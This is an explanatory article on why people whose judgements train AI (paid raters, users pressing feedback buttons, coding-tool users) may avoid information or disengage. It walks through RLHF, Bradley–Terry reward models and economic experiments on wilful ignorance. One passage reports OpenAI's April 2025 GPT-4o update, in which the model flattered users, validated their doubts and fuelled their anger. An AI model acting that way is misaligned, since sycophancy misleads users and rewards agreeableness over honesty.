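# Information avoidance and disengagement among people whose judgements train AI

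## How human judgements train AI, and what raters could avoid knowing

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgements. People compare answers, press feedback buttons or just use a product, and developers use the records to train the next version. Anyone whose judgements or choices are used for training is a feedback provider, whether a paid rater, a user or a participant in an experiment. Feedback providers have some influence over how an AI will treat other people, and they can often learn something about the effects. Psychologists and economists have shown in other settings that people turn down free and useful information when they expect it to be unpleasant. Feedback providers may do the same, and in experiments on the question, most participants skipped information about AI training. They may also stop paying attention for other reasons. In either case, developers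 could be training on worse judgements than they think.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method of training AI on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (requests typed to the AI), and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. Records of which output a person judged better,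 out of two or more, are called preference data.

OpenAI fitted a second model, called the reward model, to these rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how highly the contractors would rate that answer. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human labelled anything at that stage, so the contractors' earlier rankings indirectly determined which answers were favoured, though no contractor had seen those answers. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

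Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Give answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A will win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Fitting estimates the scores from the votes. If 75 of 100 raters chose A, the gap that best explains their votes is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1; if they split evenly, it is zero. When a pair has only one vote, training adjusts the scores slightly to reduce the penalty −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads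 by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

The formula uses only which answer won, not how the rater decided. A careless vote therefore counts as much as a considered one, and random votes pull the estimated gap towards zero. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that the single score reflects the rater's psychology and the interface as well as helpfulness, tone and length. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, offered a "tie" button, but Anthropic's early interface for training Claude had an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so a rater who had no opinion or had not read the answers still had to lean one way. Developers usually reduce such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so that rater's guess enters the data as a preference.

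### Who gives the feedback, and what becomes of it

Paid raters know that judging is their job, and they usually work through vendors. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human preference data costs around half a million dollars and runs over several batches, with much of the early work thrown away. The laboratory and the vendor agree on detailed labelling instructions, which outsiders rarely see.

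The position of users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is less clear, because the button is also a way to complain or say thanks. Their clicks can substantially affect training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o, for which the company added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

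Other people train AI without expressing a judgement. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how acceptance of a suggestion becomes a reward. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The reward comes directly from the programmer's keystroke, without a separate reward model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor also converts users' responses to Composer, its larger coding model, into rewards and can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours.

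The groups differ greatly in pivotality, which here means how much one person's decision changes the trained AI's behaviour. If OpenAI's 40 contractors shared the ranking evenly, each handled about 800 prompts, and one contractor with unusual preferences could plausibly have shifted the model. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so no single keystroke can noticeably change it, and a programmer has little reason to feel responsible for the result.

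AI models now supply much of this feedback as well. Some tasks need no preferences from anyone because a program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes training on these tasks separately and using preference data only for the rest. Even for the rest, developers increasingly have one AI model grade another against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, traces this practice to late 2024 and 2025.

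Training still uses human judgement, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company may also train on users' chats and coding sessions when they press a feedback button or otherwise give permission. The summary lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the preferences came from people or machines. Either is possible, since Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a long statement of the values Anthropic intends it to have, to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

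In other laboratories, human votes train the AI judge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that reasons in words about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA trained it on its own human preference dataset, votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) records that the company reused the same data mixture for another model a few months later. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, applies the name RLHF to a process with no new human labels, in which an existing open reward model provides every score. A reward model can also stand in for raters in research. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) drew simulated votes from Bradley–Terry probabilities, computed using a model trained on real human feedback. A person's vote may now pass through a public dataset and an AI judge before it affects any assistant, and may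 continue to do so for years, so it would be difficult to trace even for someone who wanted to.

### Information avoidance

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of evidence that people avoid information even when ignorance gives them no strategic advantage. For example, investors look at their portfolios less when markets fall, and managers avoid arguments against decisions they have provisionally made. In the standard economic account, they have no reason to do this, because at worst they could ignore the information.

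Information avoidance, in the broad sense, is failing to acquire information that is easy to get. It can be active, when someone chooses not to know, or passive, as when someone scrolls past a notice without deciding whether to read it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein restrict their review to active avoidance, which they say requires that the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free.

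These conditions help to mark off avoidance from three other things that look like it.

- **Not being told.** A rater whose employer never mentions what the comparisons are for has nothing to avoid. The ignorance is the employer's doing.
- **Not caring.** An indifferent person may leave a link unopened but would give up nothing to keep it closed. Someone who is actively avoiding the information would, which is why experimenters attach a price to it.
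- **Ordinary fatigue.** Reading takes time and attention, and a person at the end of a long shift may skip a report simply to save both. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein do not count this as active avoidance, because the information has a real cost.

Another difference between fatigue and avoidance is that a tired rater should skip good and bad news about equally, whereas an avoider's choice depends on what the news is likely to be. In an online experiment reported in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) found that participants wanted their test results more when they expected them to be favourable.

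Outside the laboratory, cases of active avoidance are usually mixed with cases where people miss information for other reasons. The 2017 review cites a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never returned for the result, and of these, 23% said they were afraid of it. Fear may also have kept away some who did not admit to it, but counting every uncollected result as active avoidance would overstate the problem. Likewise, a count of feedback providers who never open a page about AI training could overstate how many are actively avoiding it.

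Much of the research attributes active avoidance to image concerns, meaning concerns about how one's actions look to oneself (self-image) or to others (social image). A rater who checks her accuracy score in private risks only her self-image. If her supervisor can see the score, or whether she looked at it, her social image is also at stake, which might make her more likely to look.

### What feedback providers could avoid learning

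A feedback provider might prefer not to know that their judgements train an AI, what the trained AI then does, how good the judgements were, or how the people affected feel about them.

Companies often disclose that people's input may train AI, but the notices are easy to pass over. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI repeatedly notified customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on its testing page that their data could train further models. On a public help page, Anthropic explains its rule about feedback buttons. Users can read such notices or click past them, and most who click past presumably do so passively. Arena visitors are harder to classify, because someone who voted in order to rank chatbots might know that companies train on the votes but not which ones.

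Raters can often learn something about what the trained AI does by trying the finished product. A ChatGPT user who had rewarded flattering replies could also read OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, a week after the update launched, and reach the uncomfortable conclusion that their ratings may have contributed to the model's flattery. Particular behaviour is harder to trace to particular judgements. Lambert observes that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions given to its raters. Raters are not avoiding information if only the developer has it.

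Of the things raters could avoid knowing, the quality of their own judgements is the closest to what researchers have studied in other jobs. Golman and colleagues give the example of teachers who do not read their teaching ratings and so lose the chance to improve. They add that the people with most to gain from feedback are often the most likely to avoid it. In preference work, people compare answers where none is simply correct, such as when they judge which of two poems is better. A quality score therefore has to measure agreement with other raters, with an expert or with the instructions. A rater can dismiss a low score as a difference of taste, which may make it less painful to receive and also less useful.

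The feelings of affected people are probably the hardest of the four for a working rater to learn about. An experimenter can pass on a message from someone the AI treated badly, but a rater at home, judging medical or legal answers for an unnamed client, would have to seek out such a person.

These facts are threatening in different ways, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. A poor accuracy score reflects on a rater's competence. News that the AI harmed someone reflects on the rater's conduct. Avoiding such news can become wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information about how one's actions affect others in order to act selfishly with less discomfort. A rater could easily dread the score but be curious about the AI.

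### Strategic disengagement

Strategic disengagement means deliberately withholding attention, effort or participation because doing so serves one's interests or comfort. For example, a rater who is paid per task earns more per hour by picking the longer answer without reading either one. A user who never uses the feedback buttons, in order to keep private conversations out of a training set, is also withholding participation, quite possibly for good reasons. Lapses from tiredness do not count because the person did not choose them.

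Disengagement and information avoidance can each occur without the other. The piece-rate rater may know exactly what the comparisons train and how poor the resulting labels are, and the user who leaves the buttons alone may have read the privacy policy carefully before deciding to. A conscientious rater might read every answer twice and follow the instructions exactly, yet decline to open her accuracy report or try the AI she helped to train. Her labels would not show that she was avoiding information. The piece-rate rater's haste might show up in response times, though a tired colleague's response times would look much the same.

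## Theories of why people choose not to know

Suppose a rater is deciding whether to reread the labelling instructions, which would take time that she values at 2. Rereading is worth 6 to her if her labels have been poor and nothing if they have been good, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Without more information she should reread, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1. If she first saw a free accuracy report, she would reread only if her labels were poor, and her expected gain would be 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2, so the report is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her.

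On the standard account, no free report could be worth less than zero. If u(a, s) is the payoff from action a when the state of the world is s, then

E[maxₐ u(a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

The left side is her expected payoff if she sees the state before acting, and the right side is her expected payoff if she does not. The left side cannot be smaller, because she can always ignore what she saw.

The result assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows, that she cares only about what happens and not about what she believes, and that looking takes no effort. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) calls settings that meet the first assumption non-strategic. Self-signalling and information-gap theory drop the second assumption, and theories in which attention takes effort drop the third. All three assumptions can hold when a person's judgement is unlikely to affect the outcome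 (low pivotality), but the information is then worth so little that she has hardly any reason to want it.

### Self-signalling

Bénabou and Tirole developed a series of economic models, starting in 2002, in which a person's identity is a set of beliefs about her own traits. People in these models cannot observe their own character directly, so they infer it from what they do, much as an outsider would. This gives them a reason to do things that will look good to them later. They must also forget some of their reasons for acting because, as Bénabou and Henkel explain, a person learns nothing new about herself from an action if she remembers exactly why she took it. For example, a rater might remember next month that she never opened a report on the AI she helped to train, but forget that she had guessed what was in it.

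A small example shows how concern for one's image can make free information unwelcome. A person chooses between an option that pays her 6 and one that pays her 5. These payoffs come from a laboratory game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007. The option paying 6 harms someone else in one of two equally likely states, and she can find out the state for free before choosing. Her image is worth 2 times her belief that she is a good person. That belief is 0.8 after an informed choice that harms nobody, 0.6 after taking the 6 without finding out the state, and 0.1 after taking the 6 while knowing that it does harm.

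If she looks and finds that the 6 is harmless, she takes it and ends with 6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7.6. If she finds that it does harm, she takes the 5 and ends with 5 + 1.6 = 6.6, because taking the 6 anyway would leave her with only 6 + 0.2 = 6.2. Looking therefore gives her an average of (7.6 + 6.6)/2 = 7.1, while taking the 6 without looking gives her 6 + 1.2 = 7.2. She prefers not to know because, if she learned that the 6 does harm, she would act fairly and take the 5.

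Looking would improve her image by 0.4 on average but cost her 0.5 in money, because half the time she would give up 1. She would therefore pay up to 0.1 to stay ignorant. This result depends on the weight she puts on her image, which is 2 here. With the same beliefs and a weight below about 1.4, she would take the 6 even if she knew of the harm. With a weight above 2.5, she would look, because the better image would be worth more to her than the money. So the people who avoid the information but would behave well if they had it are those who care a moderate amount about their image.

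The example assumes the three beliefs. A full model must derive them in equilibrium, where everyone's choice is best given the beliefs and the beliefs are accurate given who makes each choice. For 0.6 to be accurate, six in ten of the people who take the 6 without looking must be good. If almost all of them were selfish and the belief fell to 0.1, ignorance would be worth only 6.2, and the person in the example would look.

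Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, built such a model. A person decides whether to take an action that costs her c and benefits others by W, which is either w (with probability p) or zero. Her utility is

a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | what she knew and did].

Here a is 1 if she takes the action and 0 if not, I is 1 if she first learns W and 0 if not, and k is the price of learning W. Her type θ is how much she cares about others, which the example left out. The last term is her image, weighted by μ. Her image is the value of θ that an observer would infer from her information and her action. In self-signalling, the observer is the person herself, who lacks full access to her own motives. Some people in the model care only about money, and the rest have values of θ spread between 0 and 1.

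If p is high enough and learning costs little or nothing, the model has an equilibrium with a cut-off value of θ. People above it learn W and help when help is useful. People below it who care about their image stay ignorant and keep their money. Staying ignorant hurts their image only moderately, because many others who stay ignorant also care somewhat about other people. Refusing to help after learning that help is useful would group them with those who care only about money. In a later draft, Grossman and van der Weele note that this equilibrium exists even if nobody is purely selfish.

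The model has another equilibrium, in which ignorance looks even worse than informed selfishness. In that case, nobody who cares about her image stays ignorant when learning is easy. Deliberate ignorance can therefore work as an excuse in the model, depending on how people regard it. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), describes ignorance as preserving the idea that one would have behaved well if informed, which is true of the person in the example.

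Grossman and van der Weele tested the theory that ignorance protects self-image by changing when people could look. In one version of the game, participants could learn the state before choosing. In another, they could look only after committing to a choice for each state. If the theory is right, ignorance should be less appealing once the moral choice is made. In the first version 54% stayed ignorant, against 26% in the second. Looking took the same effort in both versions, and the information was useful only in the first, so neither effort nor usefulness explains the difference. Fear of bad news does not explain it well either. Of the 17 people who had committed to the selfish option in both states, 29% declined to look, as did 27% of the 15 who had chosen fairly, but these groups are too small to rule out a real difference.

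Self-image probably does not explain all of the avoidance, even in this game. Bénabou and Henkel cite an experiment in which Exley and Kessler attributed 19% to 34% of the avoidance to self-image.

### Information gaps and unpleasant answers

Even a rater who has no moral choice to make can find an accuracy report unwelcome. The reason is less obvious in her case, because a rational person cannot expect a report, on average, to lower her opinion of her work. If she thinks her labels have an even chance of being poor, she should expect good and bad news to be equally likely.

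Golman and Loewenstein (2018), in *Information Gaps*, use attention to explain why people choose not to know. An information gap is a specific question that a person is aware of but cannot answer. In their theory, a belief affects how a person feels in proportion to the attention she gives it, and learning the answer to a question draws attention to it. Suppose a rater thinks her labels are equally likely to be good or poor, and that poor labels feel like −10 per unit of attention and good labels feel like 0. Before she finds out, she gives the question one unit of attention and feels 0.5 × (−10) = −5. If reading a report on her labels would double her attention for a while, she can expect to feel 0.5 × (−20) = −10 afterwards. If poor labels instead felt like 0 and good labels like +10, reading the report would raise her expected feeling from 5 to 10.

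Golman and colleagues divided the desire for information into three parts:

desire to know = usefulness + curiosity + motivated attention.

In this model, curiosity is the gain from reducing uncertainty while attention stays the same, and it is never negative. It is stronger when the question is important or fresh in the person's mind. Motivated attention is the gain or loss from thinking more about the answer, and it is a loss when the likely answers are bad. A person avoids the information only when this loss is greater than her curiosity and the usefulness of the answer combined.

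Their experiments used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who are more like paid raters than students are. In the experiment on test results mentioned earlier, 498 people took a test of recognising emotions in faces. The experimenters then showed each person two possible scores, one of which was true. To find out which, participants had to do a dull three-minute task for no pay. The task was completed by 60% of participants when both scores were above average, and 39% still completed it when both were below average. People who scored badly might also have been less willing to do more work, but the experimenters had randomly given some participants an easier test, and 59% of them completed the task, compared with 44% of the others.

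A rival explanation is that people are risk-averse about their beliefs, so bad news hurts more than good news pleases. Golman and colleagues object that in many such models, someone who avoids information when she expects bad outcomes must also avoid it when she expects good ones. Their own theory does not imply this, because in it people welcome paying extra attention to a pleasant answer.

### The cost of attention and low pivotality

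*The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, a survey of formal theories, calls it "the boring case" when people forgo information because it costs too much to acquire. This could still be the most common case among people paid per task. A rater who earns $18 an hour gives up $3 by spending ten minutes on a report, so she should skip it if it is worth less than that to her. She would read it if her employer paid for the time, and she would not mind a colleague telling her what it said.

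The effort of learning something cannot explain why anyone would pay not to know, as Bénabou and Henkel point out, but it can make avoidance easier to excuse. Someone who skips a long report can tell herself that she was busy, which is less damaging to believe than that she did not want to find out. A small effort could therefore lead people to avoid more information than the effort alone would justify.

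When a rater has little influence over the outcome (low pivotality), she gains little from knowing more. Suppose she would value preventing some harmful behaviour in an AI at $1,000, and her share of the influence is one in 5,000. Information that let her use that share well would be worth about 20 cents to her, far less than ten minutes of her time. If reading took no time, the information would still be worth reading. Low pivotality can therefore explain why people do not look for information, but not why they would refuse information already in front of them.

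People may also be less curious about a question when their answer is less likely to affect the outcome. Golman and colleagues gave online workers a series of picture puzzles and offered a $2 bonus for solving three particular ones. For one group, the last and hardest puzzle usually decided whether they won the bonus. The other group had usually lost it already on earlier puzzles. After learning they had missed the bonus, participants could click repeatedly to see the answer to the last puzzle, without knowing how many clicks it would take. Among those who had failed that puzzle, the first group clicked 5.7 times on average and the second 4.3 times, although the answer could no longer earn them anything. The puzzle affected only the participants' own pay, so the result is at most suggestive about how people respond to having little influence over an AI.

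### When other people do not look either

The models above consider one person at a time. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) examines whether one person's ignorance encourages another's. Its model builds on earlier work by Bénabou and concerns dread of a bad outcome, not self-image. A group of n people faces either a good state or a bad one. Each person who learns the state early reduces the damage in the bad state for everybody, by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the bad state is worse when more people stay ignorant.

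People in the model also have feelings about the payoff they expect. In one case, dread grows faster than the expected loss. Suppose dread equals the square of the expected loss, the good and bad states are equally likely, and the good state involves no loss. Staying ignorant adds 1 to the loss in the bad state.

- **Few others stay ignorant.** If she looks, the loss in the bad state is 2. Her dread is then 4 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, or 2 on average. If she does not look, her expected loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and her dread is 2.25. She looks.
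- **Many others stay ignorant.** If she looks, the loss in the bad state is 4, and her average dread is 16/2 = 8. If she does not look, her expected loss is 2.5 and her dread is 6.25. She does not look.

Other people's ignorance can make the truth harder to face, but Sonderegger and colleagues show that it can also make a person more likely to seek the truth. This can happen if her feelings change sharply only around some reference level, because once her prospects are bad enough, bad news would make her feel little worse.

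If the group is so large that her own ignorance adds almost nothing to the loss, even in the first case her dread from not looking falls to about 1, while her dread from looking stays at 2. That leaves her with a reason to avoid the news and no practical reason to look.

Sonderegger and colleagues tested the model on 465 participants in Nottingham, in 17 sessions of about 27 people. At the end of a session, the whole group would hear either a series of distressing screams or nothing. Participants chose whether to find out immediately which it would be or to wait. Each person who chose to find out lowered the volume of any screams for everybody by about 2 points out of 100. The experimenters told participants in some sessions that 80% of an earlier group had avoided the information, and in other sessions that 20% had.

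Participants who heard the higher figure expected more of their own group to avoid the information (59%, against 37%) and were more likely to avoid it themselves (33%, against 24%). They also expected to feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, but no different if they learned that the screams were not, a pattern that simple imitation would not produce. The effect on avoidance was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the test treated participants as independent even though the experimenters had assigned the treatment to whole sessions. Participants who heard the higher figure also came to think the screams were more likely, which may explain part of the effect.

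When the experimenters asked participants what they would do for each possible share of avoiders, 42% always chose to find out and 9% always chose to wait. About 21% avoided the information only if enough others did, and 19% avoided it only if few enough others did. Sonderegger and colleagues then simulated groups of 13. Some of these groups were less mixed than real ones, containing only people who avoid the information if enough others do and a few who always avoid it. In those groups, raising the share who always avoid it from 10% to 20% moved the median outcome from 22% ignorant to everyone ignorant.

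Most participants looked, even though each had only about a thirtieth of the influence over the volume. Most of those who did not look reported a strong preference for waiting, so they were not indifferent. Both findings suggest that low influence alone does not determine who looks, at least in groups of this size.

### Predictions for one rater among thousands

Nobody developed these theories to explain AI training, so applying them to it is inference. One example is a rater, one of 5,000, who could open a page describing how the trained AI treats people.

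Under self-signalling, she has a reason to avoid the page only if reading it would oblige her to make a sacrifice, such as working more slowly for less pay. Her lack of influence weakens that obligation. If careful labels hardly help anyone, even a caring person might knowingly rush, so rushing is weak evidence of her character and she has little need to protect her self-image by staying ignorant. Avoidance should then be less common than in a two-person game. This holds if she judges herself by the effects of her work, but the number of colleagues she has makes no difference if she judges herself by whether she works carefully.

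Information-gap theory doesn't clearly predict whether she would read the page, because having little influence makes the news less interesting but also less painful. Its prediction about her accuracy report is clearer. Because the report concerns her own ability, she should dread a bad score as much among 5,000 raters as among five. If her small influence on the outcome were all that mattered, she would ignore the page but read the report whenever it could affect her pay. If the attention required were the only deterrent, the number of raters would matter only by changing how useful the information was, and she would be more likely to read a shorter page.

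The contagion that Sonderegger and colleagues studied can occur among raters only if they share the bad outcome. That could happen if poor labels led the developer to cancel a project and all the raters lost their work. If the harm falls only on strangers, a rater in the model has no added reason to avoid looking when her colleagues do not look.

The theories differ more clearly in how they predict a rater will respond when her situation changes. Each prediction in this table assumes that only one explanation applies.

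| Change | Self-signalling | Information gaps | Cost of attention | Low pivotality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result will appear on screen unless she pays to hide it | Some pay | Some pay if they expect bad news | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |
| She has reason to expect good news | Looks more | Looks more | No change unless usefulness changes | No change unless usefulness changes |
| She can look only after her labels are final | Looks more | Still avoids bad news | Looks no more, and perhaps less | Looks no more, and perhaps less |
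| Her labels gain much more influence | Avoids more at first, then less as the stakes grow | Unclear, since curiosity and dread both grow | Looks more | Looks more |

The number of raters who open a page could fit any of the four explanations. Offering to hide the result for a fee would distinguish the two explanations in which beliefs matter from the two in which they do not. A developer could then distinguish self-signalling from dread by randomly varying whether raters can read about the AI before or after they submit their final labels, while keeping the text and the reading time the same.

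## Laboratory experiments on avoiding knowledge of harm to others

Much of the evidence on wilful ignorance comes from a short game in which a person can take a little extra money without finding out whether doing so costs a stranger a lot. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used it to test whether people who share money in experiments care about the other person or mainly dislike looking unfair. Later researchers used it to separate people who avoid information to protect their image from people who just don't pay attention. This matters for raters because a clearer screen might help those who are inattentive but not those who would rather not know.

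### The game

A decision maker chooses between options A and B, which determine how many dollars she and an anonymous recipient receive. The amounts depend on which of two equally likely states applies.

| | Conflict state: decision maker | Conflict state: recipient | Aligned state: decision maker | Aligned state: recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

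Option A always pays the decision maker $1 more than the other option. It leaves the recipient $4 worse off in the conflict state but better off in the aligned state.

In the known-information condition, decision makers knew they were in the conflict state, and 74% gave up the dollar by choosing B. In the hidden-information condition, they knew their own payments and the two possible states, but not which state applied. They could choose A or B at once, or first click a button that revealed the state for free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% never clicked, and that 86% of these people chose A. Of those who clicked and found themselves in the conflict state, 25% chose A.

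These results are hard to explain if people care only about who ends up with how much. Someone who would give up $1 to get the recipient $4 should click the button, since clicking is free and would show her which option she prefers. Only people who would take the $6 regardless have no use for the information, and they made up about a quarter of the informed group. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people choose fairly when informed mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The self-signalling models described earlier formalise this idea.

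Spiekermann describes another interpretation, developed with Weiss, in which some participants may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. By that standard, taking the $6 in ignorance is acceptable, and a participant can do it without deceiving herself. She still has a reason not to click, because the answer could oblige her to make the sacrifice. A rater who thinks she is responsible only for harms she knows about would be in the same position.

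The finding does not seem to depend on participants wanting to impress the experimenter. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original results in a double-blind version, in which experimenters cannot link choices to individuals.

### How common avoidance is

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 treatment effects from variations on the game, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people had to ask for the information than when they received it automatically. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers describe this as a fall from 55% to 39%.

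The 40% is an average over very different results, so a developer could not use it as an estimate for its own raters. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports avoidance rates from 16% to 73% in 14 of the pooled articles that used the original game. Avoidance is more common under time pressure and less common when fairness costs the decision maker less. Studies in Norway and studies of charitable donations have found no effect, and nobody has worked out why.

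The pattern appears in many countries. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) describes an experiment that Molho and others ran with 7,978 people in 20 countries. Altruistic choices were on average 20 points less common when the consequences were hidden. People who were more prone to guilt than to shame behaved more altruistically in every condition, but hiding the consequences changed their choices more. Publishing participants' informed choices online under a pseudonym made almost no difference to how much they gave. Both results fit an explanation based on self-image better than one based on social image, although an online pseudonym is a much weaker threat to reputation than a supervisor who can see a rater's screen.

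### Are people who look already more altruistic?

Participants might fail to click because they are distracted or have misunderstood the screen. Vu and colleagues tested whether this could explain all of the avoidance by comparing people who chose to see the consequences with people who saw them automatically. Vu explains in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that if only distraction and confusion kept people from clicking, those who clicked would be a random sample of participants and would choose altruistically as often as those who saw the consequences automatically. Instead, those who clicked chose altruistically 7 percentage points more often.

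By a rough calculation, nearly half of the people who did not look would have made the sacrifice had they known it would help. If 55% of everyone would choose altruistically when informed, 60% of people look, and 62% of those who look choose altruistically, then the rate among the other 40% must be (55 − 0.6 × 62)/0.4, or about 45%. This assumes that choosing to look does not itself make people more generous, which it might if they feel committed to acting on what they find.

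The researchers argue in Scientific American that confusion, laziness or even indifference could not have produced the 7-point difference alone. This is right for confusion but doubtful for laziness and indifference. A person who does not care about the recipient has no reason to click the button and would take the $6 even if informed. Likewise, if clicking is a slight nuisance, the people who care least will skip it. In both cases the people who look would be more altruistic than average, even if nobody was protecting an image. The test shows that avoidance is not random, but it cannot show how much of it comes from wanting an excuse.

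### Removing the reason to protect one's image

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, set out to measure that amount directly in six studies with 6,421 participants. The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in five of the studies and undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania in the other. In most of the online studies, payments were a tenth of the originals, so option A paid the decision maker 60 cents and option B paid 50.

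Earlier researchers had often compared the share of people who avoid the information with the share who choose selfishly when informed. They reasoned that selfish people have no use for the information, so any avoidance beyond their share must come from people protecting their image. In Exley and Kessler's Study 1, 67% avoided the information and 33% chose selfishly when informed. By that reasoning, the remaining 34 points, or 51% of all avoidance, would be image protection.

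The subtraction can undercount or overcount the people who avoid information to protect their image. A selfish person may also prefer ignorance because it makes her choice look better, and the method leaves her out. An unselfish person may pick A without noticing the reveal option, and the method counts her as protecting her image. She might be pleased to have got the extra money without knowingly hurting anyone, but she failed to look because she didn't notice the option.

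In their main control, Exley and Kessler instead sent the decision maker's payment to another stranger. They kept the rest of the screen the same, including the choice between A and B and the option to reveal the state. Because neither option paid her, a participant who wanted to think of herself as fair could reveal the state and choose fairly without giving up any money, so ignorance no longer gave her an excuse. Any avoidance that remained in this strangers-only control must have had other causes, so they attributed only the extra avoidance in the classic game to image concerns.

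| Study | Avoided, classic game | Avoided, strangers-only control | Share of avoidance due to image concerns | Share implied by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 (online) | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 (online) | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 (students, tenfold stakes) | 62% | 41% | 34% | not measured |
| 5 (online) | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 (online, tenfold stakes) | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

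In every study, avoidance was higher when the decision maker could gain from it, though the difference in Study 5 was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Weighted by study size, avoidance averaged roughly 68% in the classic game and 52% in the control, so image concerns account for a little under a quarter of avoidance in the classic game. Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the exact percentages, which vary from study to study. Each comparison involved about 400 people, except in the student study, which had 222, and the differences have standard errors of about 5 percentage points or more.

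The students avoided the information least often in the control, and a larger share of their avoidance was due to image concerns than in the other groups. Stakes alone do not explain this, because online workers playing for the same amounts in Study 6 avoided the information 52% of the time in the control. Perhaps people in a laboratory pay more attention, so less of their avoidance is accidental.

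### Objections to the control

Participants might pay less attention when none of the money is theirs. Avoidance in the strangers-only control would then be too high, and the comparison would understate image concerns. Exley and Kessler's first reply is that the result held when they raised the stakes tenfold. They also analysed the problem with a simple model. Suppose a share α of participants think about whether to reveal the state, and a share F of these decide against it. The others choose carelessly and miss the information with probability p. Then

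avoidance = (1 − α)p + αF.

The screen had three options (A, B and reveal), two of which let participants skip the information, so p is two-thirds for someone who picks at random and higher for someone in a hurry. Avoidance in the control never exceeded 56%, so F must be smaller than p, and any loss of attention raises avoidance. For example, if p = 0.67 and F = 0.40, a 10-point drop in attention would raise avoidance by 0.10 × (0.67 − 0.40), or about 2.7 points.

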